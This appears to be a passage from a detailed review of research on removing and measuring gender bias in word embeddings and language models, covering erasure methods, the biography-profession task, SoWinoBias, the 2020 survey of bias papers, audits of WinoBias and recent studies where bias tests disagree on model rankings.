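With 125 dimensions kept, a neural network's accuracy at recovering gender from GloVe vectors fell from 100% to 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing and far below the accuracy Gonen and Goldberg found for hard debiasing or GN-GloVe. The removal moderately distorted the similarities between words. Their correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64, and on average about three quarters of the words in the nearer half of a word's surroundings stayed in that half, compared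 with the half expected by chance.

Even if one classifier predicts gender poorly from the vectors, a better classifier may still succeed. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier non-linear methods left gender partly recoverable. Their method, Obliviator, gradually reduces a general measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and gender, while trying to preserve the information needed for the vectors' intended use.

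In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report a better trade-off than Obliviator. They train one network to compress a vector and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the gender label. They prove that if the second network rebuilds the vector perfectly and the compressed version is statistically independent of gender, no classifier of any kind can recover gender from the compressed version, and all the other information survives. They acknowledge that real training may not reach these conditions.

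Their proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping. This assumption fails in ordinary text, where terms like "nurse" and "knee surgery" have both a meaning and a gender association. Simai and colleagues note that in such cases a method cannot erase gender perfectly and also preserve everything else perfectly. This puts the earlier dispute over harmless associations in mathematical terms, as a choice about how much ordinary meaning to give up.

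As of late 2026, researchers can block linear classifiers with a simple formula. They can also reduce the accuracy of the non-linear classifiers they test to near chance, but they can't guarantee this for realistic data. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method could block non-linear classifiers without damaging the vectors, unless its designers knew in detail how the data arose. Recent work tries to limit the damage instead. *MANCE* (2026), for example, can be added to any eraser to keep the edited vectors similar to ones a model would naturally produce.

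### Predicting professions from biographies

The closest test of Gonen and Goldberg's résumé scenario uses about 400,000 short online biographies. A classifier predicts from each biography which of 28 professions the person has. For each profession, researchers compare the share of women the classifier identifies correctly with the share of men. They then combine the differences into a single gap by taking their root mean square. A gap of zero would mean that the two shares are equal in every profession.

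Ravfogel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted names and pronouns from the biographies. The difference between the classifier's results for women and men in a profession still correlated at 0.71 with the percentage of women in it, so the remaining words still gave the classifier implicit cues to gender. INLP lowered the correlation to 0.425 without deleting the names and pronouns.

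The table gives results for BERT, a 2018 language model. Each team edited the vectors from BERT's last layer and left the model itself unchanged. The teams used different classifiers, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Profession accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gender gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, original classifier | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
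| LEACE, retrained classifier | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions kept | 79.5% | 70.1% | 0.156 | 0.106 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 79.5% | 54.1% | 0.156 | 0.082 |

Removing gender information narrowed the gap in every case, which is evidence that recoverable gender affects decisions in at least one realistic task. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the vectors edited by LEACE, most of the gap returned, although the guarantee against linear classifiers still held. This is possible because LEACE equalises averages over all biographies, whereas the gap compares men and women within each profession. The reduction may have lasted better with INLP because its designers trained each gender classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession, so the method also had to remove gender information within professions.

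With 50 dimensions kept, LEOPARD reduced the accuracy of gender recovery to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the more common gender. Half of the gender gap in profession classification remained, but the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to about 0.01, so the remaining errors no longer followed the stereotype. The removal also lowered the classifier's accuracy, so that it got almost half of the professions wrong.

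### SoWinoBias

Dawkins designed a test for bias that passes only through stereotyped words. Unlike WinoBias, SoWinoBias (short for Second Order WinoBias) has no gendered words at all:

- "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful."
- "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful."

In both sentences, "they" refers to the person who is liked. The first is pro-stereotypical because the adjective and the occupation it describes are both stereotypically female. The second is anti-stereotypical. Sentences with negative adjectives such as "hysterical" use "disliked" instead of "liked". There are 4,096 pro-stereotypical and 4,096 anti-stereotypical sentences, and bias is measured as the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

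Dawkins trained a 2018 coreference system with each embedding, first on ordinary text and then with gender-swapped text added. The recovery columns show how accurately a linear SVM and an RBF-kernel SVM predicted the original gender lean of strongly biased words. GN-GloVe is shown without its gender coordinate.

| Embedding | Gender recovery, linear | Gender recovery, RBF | WinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap with swapped text |
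|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 100% | 29.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 92.5% | 94.6% | 7.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 99.1% | 99.4% | 2.3 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 95.3% | 96.0% | 19.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 52.9% | 74.8% | 10.0 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

On SoWinoBias, linear removal of gender information was neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent biased behaviour. INLP almost eliminated linear recovery and weakened the link between the adjectives and the stereotyped occupations more than any other method, yet it had the largest gap on ordinary training text. GN-GloVe had the smallest gap of all once the training text included swapped genders, even though a linear classifier could recover the original gender lean of 99.1% of the words.

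The result does not show whether removing gender information completely would be enough. The RBF classifier still identified gender from INLP's vectors 74.8% of the time, and a neural coreference system can also use non-linear patterns. Ravfogel and colleagues had reported chance accuracy for the same type of classifier, but their neural network reached 85.0%, which also shows that non-linear information remained. Still, the remaining information cannot by itself explain why INLP did worse than embeddings that retained far more.

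Results from one coreference system can disprove a general rule, but they cannot establish that recoverability never matters. Dawkins's system used vectors from ELMo, an early language model, and left them unchanged, so some of the bias may have come from them. The WinoBias gaps varied greatly between systems. RAN's gap was 0.4 points in an older system without ELMo and 19.6 in Dawkins's, while GN-GloVe's was 16.1 in the older system and 2.3 in Dawkins's. The paper gives one result per condition and does not measure how much results vary between training runs. Nobody has explained why swapped text nearly doubled the gap for hard debiasing.

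With plain GloVe, the system got only 55.5% of the SoWinoBias sentences right, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two people. The bias gap therefore mostly reflects which occupation the system favoured when it could not determine the answer. GN-GloVe with swapped text narrowed that gap and also raised average accuracy to 70.9%.

### Embedding measures and language models

Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a broader study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021). They compared bias measured in embeddings with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages. They urged researchers to measure bias in the applications themselves.

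Newer work on language models suggests that testing behaviour alone can also mislead. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how several models with publicly available weights internally represent a user's expertise. Gender, race and socioeconomic status affected this representation even where tests of the models' answers found no difference between groups. Altering the representation changed the models' behaviour, including in a hiring task. The experiment shows that such hidden bias can influence decisions, but not how often it does so when researchers don't intervene.

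Changing the training text, as Zhao's team did alongside WinoBias in 2018, is the approach with the most consistent record. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025), Zhao and others found in 2019 that adding gender-swapped text reduced bias in a coreference system using ELMo, while neutralizing the vectors at test time worked only partly. *Rewriting History* (2025) extends this to the text used to train language models. Swapping pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions narrowed the accuracy gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences in models of two sizes.

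Hossain and colleagues further trained BERT and similar models on gender-balanced text. In the smaller version of BERT, their bias score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. They calculate this score from the model's predictions of missing words, which the extra training directly adjusts. The drop is therefore weaker evidence about how the model would treat men and women in other tasks.

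## What harm the research meant by bias

The experiments so far all assume that gender associations in language software are worth removing. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, asked researchers to explain why. They argue that calling a system biased is a value judgement, because it implies that some of its behaviour is harmful, and that anyone who does so should say what the harm is, who suffers it and why it counts as harm. In their view, most NLP papers on bias did not explain this.

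The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between social groups, as when a résumé filter rejects qualified women. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A search engine that shows mostly men for "computer scientist" does this kind of harm even if no woman loses a job because of it.

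### The survey of 146 papers

Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, for papers with the keywords "bias" or "fairness" that were available before May 2020. They discarded papers that used the words in other senses, followed citations to find relevant papers without the keywords, and checked conferences in neighbouring fields. This produced 146 papers, of which 54 dealt with embeddings and 20 with coreference.

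They sorted each paper by its motivation (the problem it described) and by its technique (what it measured or tried to reduce). A paper could fall into several categories.

| Category | Papers by technique | Papers by motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 4 | 30 |
| Stereotyping | 58 | 50 |
| Other representational harms | 43 | 52 |
| Questionable correlations | 42 | 47 |
| Vague or unstated | 0 | 23 |
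| Surveys and similar overviews | 20 | 20 |

"Other representational harms" include demeaning language and systems that work less well for some groups. "Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behaviour and language associated with a group, such as when a toxicity filter reacts to the word "gay".

The largest mismatch is in the first row. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason for their work, but only four had a technique that addressed it. The survey's appendix shows that two of those four had only vague motivations, so just two of the 30 papers had a technique that matched their stated reason.

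According to Blodgett and colleagues, researchers often find stereotypes in an embedding and justify the work by imagining how those stereotypes might affect a résumé filter, without testing one. About 16% of the papers they reviewed paired an immediate representational harm with a more distant allocational one.

The survey also reports that 32% of the papers had no apparent normative reason (no stated view about what is right or wrong), and that many of these focused on system performance instead. The 32% figure is probably too high, because it matches the 47 papers in the "questionable correlations" row, but the appendix also lists 32 of those under at least one harm. Only 15 papers, about 10% of the total, have questionable correlations as their sole motivation.

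Sorting the papers required judgement, and the survey doesn't report how often the people sorting them agreed. Some of the classifications are hard to reconcile. At least three of the four papers whose techniques are listed under allocational harms are about predicting occupations from online biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the same task, but the survey lists their technique only under representational harms.

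Blodgett and colleagues make three recommendations:

1. Draw on research outside NLP about how language maintains social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as harmful in themselves.
2. State explicitly why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom.
3. Study the experiences of the people a system affects, and question the balance of power between them and the technologists, including whether anyone should build the system at all.

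Research on toxicity detectors nearly meets the second recommendation. These programs rate tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. Two of the papers explained that this could worsen attitudes towards the dialect, lead platforms to remove its speakers' posts, and pressure them to change how they write. Blodgett and colleagues still criticise both papers for ignoring existing research on the dialect and on racial hierarchies.

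### How Zhao's papers fared

The survey covers five papers with Zhao as first author.

| Paper | Motivation | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Bias amplification (2017) | Stereotyping, questionable correlations | Questionable correlations |
| WinoBias (2018) | Stereotyping | Stereotyping |
| GN-GloVe (2018) | Allocational, stereotyping, other representational | Stereotyping |
| Contextual embeddings (2019) | Vague or unstated | Stereotyping |
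| Multilingual embeddings (2020) | Vague or unstated | Allocational, stereotyping |

The match between aim and measurement is closest in WinoBias, which set out to study stereotyping and measured it. GN-GloVe is one of the survey's main examples of a mismatch. Zhao and colleagues had warned that résumé filters and job recommendation systems might discriminate against candidates by gender, and that a search for "computer scientist" might rank men above women, "hindering women from being recognized". But they tested occupation words, analogies and coreference, not job candidates or search results.

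The 2020 paper compares how well a classifier predicts women's and men's occupations from biographies in several languages. This task is much closer to a hiring decision, but Blodgett and colleagues found that the paper gave only a vague reason for studying it.

The survey also lists Gonen and Goldberg's critique under stereotyping and under surveys and meta-analyses, but not under allocational harm, although they too warned about a biased résumé classifier. This may be because they raised it as a consequence of their results and not as the reason for their study. They didn't test such a classifier either, so neither side of the dispute over GN-GloVe had measured the harm they warned about.

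### Whether an embedding can have a stated harm

A defender of GN-GloVe could reply that nobody can say in advance what harm a general-purpose embedding might cause, because the same vectors might be used in a search engine, a translation program or a social-science study that needs the gender associations.

This reply has some merit, and treating representational harms as harmful in themselves does not fully answer it. An embedding is a table of numbers that few people ever see, and its stereotypes misrepresent someone only when software reproduces them in search results, translations or other output. Even representational harm therefore usually depends on how people use the embedding.

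But designers can still describe a harm conditionally. For example, if a search engine uses these vectors, it may rank men above equally relevant women and make female scientists less visible. Zhao and colleagues did almost exactly this when they named possible uses, the people affected and how the harm would occur, so they largely met the second recommendation. But they did not test for the harm they had named, which would have required choosing an application. Measuring the embedding was not a good substitute, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues later found that such measurements do not reliably predict bias in applications.

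People who evaluate real products also report that general-purpose tests are of limited use. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on large language models. All 12 had rejected publicly available tests because the tests did not suit the system they were evaluating. Seven felt unable to use tests whose concepts lacked a clear definition or a basis in theory. Few of the people the team approached agreed to take part, so the interviews show that these problems occur but not how common they are. Researchers can define a test's concepts in advance, but they cannot check whether the test suits a system until they know what the system is for.

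### The audit of WinoBias

WinoBias's technique matched its motivation, but its sentences might still measure stereotyping badly. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined it and three similar datasets. Four of the researchers listed pitfalls, from typing errors to sentences that mix several stereotypes, and looked for them in random samples of 100 tests from each of the larger datasets.

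An estimated 38% of WinoBias's Type 2 pairs, which can be resolved using grammar, were free of all the listed pitfalls, compared with 22% of Type 1 pairs, which require knowledge of the world. Ignoring basic faults such as grammatical errors raises these figures only to 48% and 28%. In two tests that relied on sentences from crowd workers, at most 6% of pairs were free of pitfalls, compared with 58% in Winogender, another coreference test.

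One faulty WinoBias item reads, "The supervisor berated the accountant for failure to adhere to her protocol." The answer key links "her" to the accountant, but the protocol could just as easily be the supervisor's. In another item, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because the labourer is stronger, which adds a stereotype about physical strength to the one about occupations.

If the answer key is wrong, a system that interprets the sentence correctly loses points on both the "he" and the "she" version. This lowers both scores but does not by itself create a gap between them, so such errors are unlikely to explain the 21-point average gap that Zhao's team found in 2018. The item about strength is a more serious problem, because a system could show a gap on it without having learned any stereotype about labourers or clerks. The gap would still show that gender affected the answer, but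 not which stereotype was responsible.

With samples of this size, chance alone could shift the percentages by about ten points in either direction. The main text also gives no figure for agreement between the people who labelled the pairs.

### Zhao's response to the survey

Zhao took up the survey's criticism in later work. She is one of the joint first authors of Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, who agree that tests of bias often fail to specify the harm they measure. They define five harms:

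- **Stereotyping:** applying overgeneralised beliefs about a group to its members.
- **Disparagement:** treating a group as less valuable or less deserving of respect.
- **Dehumanization:** portraying a group as less than human.
- **Erasure:** representing a group too little or not at all.
- **Quality of service:** working less well for some groups than for others.

In a 2022 revision, they used these labels to tag 43 existing measures. They gave WinoBias two labels, stereotyping and erasure. A system that links "he" to a doctor more readily than "she" shows stereotyping. Other WinoBias items do not correspond to an explicit stereotype but reflect how rarely some genders appear in text. WinoBias combines both in a single score, so the score does not show which harm a system is likely to do.

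Dev and colleagues contrast this with GAP, a test built from Wikipedia sentences. They classify GAP under quality of service because it compares how accurately a system resolves pronouns for women and for men. Researchers describe both WinoBias and GAP as tests of gender bias in coreference, but a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

The paper also provides questions for anyone who designs a test of bias: what the stated definition of bias is, whether the test combines several harms in one score, and whether a good result could ever show that a system has no bias. Zhao's team had already said in 2018 that a good result on WinoBias could not show that a system has no bias.

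None of this framework's five labels covers allocational harm, so it does not address the survey's most striking finding. For example, Dev and colleagues tag the multilingual biographies test as stereotyping and erasure, although the survey credited it with addressing allocational harm. They acknowledge that other researchers could reasonably choose different tags, and they warn that documenting a test does not make it valid and may give people false confidence in it.

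The organisers of the 2020 Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP asked authors to include a bias statement explaining which system behaviour they considered harmful, how it was harmful and to whom.

### Definitions of bias since 2020

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems published at leading NLP and AI conferences over about ten years. They found that 155, or 82%, did not define bias. In 61 of these, the researchers gave examples instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is male. The other 94 offered only a mathematical definition or a score. By this standard, the 2016 formula for direct bias would not count as a definition.

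It is unclear whether practice improved after the 2020 survey. According to Ghosh and Wilson's abstract, 94 of the 155 papers without a definition appeared in the five years after the survey, but their introduction gives the figure as 74 of 136. One of these figures may be a mistake, since 94 is also the number of papers with only a mathematical definition. Ghosh and Wilson also do not report how many of the 189 papers came from each period, so readers cannot calculate whether the share lacking a definition rose or fell. They found only three papers that defined bias with explicit reference to the survey's advice, although researchers had cited the survey more than 1,400 times.

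Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reports a similar lack of definitions in 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias. This is weak evidence, because Bhandari chose the papers informally and credits several of them with explicit definitions.

Unlike Blodgett and colleagues, Ghosh and Wilson do not think "bias" is always a value judgement. They treat it as a slant that may be harmless or even useful. For example, a hypothetical program that gives older adults priority for flu shots favours one age group for a good reason. Researchers using this neutral sense could measure gender associations in an embedding without claiming that the associations do harm. To justify debiasing, though, they would still need a reason to think the embedding is better without those associations.

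### Ten bias tests on the same models

If "bias" covers several things, tests of bias may disagree about which systems are most biased. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests, one of them a version of WinoBias, on ten large language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the main comparison, on gender and occupations, eight tests detected bias. On the other two, the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

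The eight tests did not agree on how to rank the models. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It came to 0.07, no better than chance. Mistral Large, for example, had by far the most stereotyped score on WinoBias, 0.83 on a scale where 0 is neutral. On a hiring test that made models choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications, it scored exactly 0. (Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose, so the rankings cover nine models.)

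The disagreement could mean that the tests are unreliable, since each had only 12 to 40 items and the models were similar. To check this, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models. Several tests then gave more consistent results, but they still did not agree with one another. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things, although they did not run WinoBias or the hiring test on the weaker models.

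The direction of the bias also differed between the tests. On WinoBias the models leaned towards the usual stereotypes, with an average score of 0.27. On the hiring test they favoured women, with an average of −0.37. Anyone who used the WinoBias results to predict which gender the models would favour in hiring would usually have been wrong. This is further reason to doubt the reasoning that Blodgett and colleagues criticised, in which researchers measure stereotyping and warn of unfair hiring.

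The hiring test is artificial, because real employers are not limited to two candidates who differ only by name. Another test, which asked for yes-or-no decisions on important matters, found almost no overall lean towards either gender. Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten tests from published descriptions and did not check their versions against the original results.
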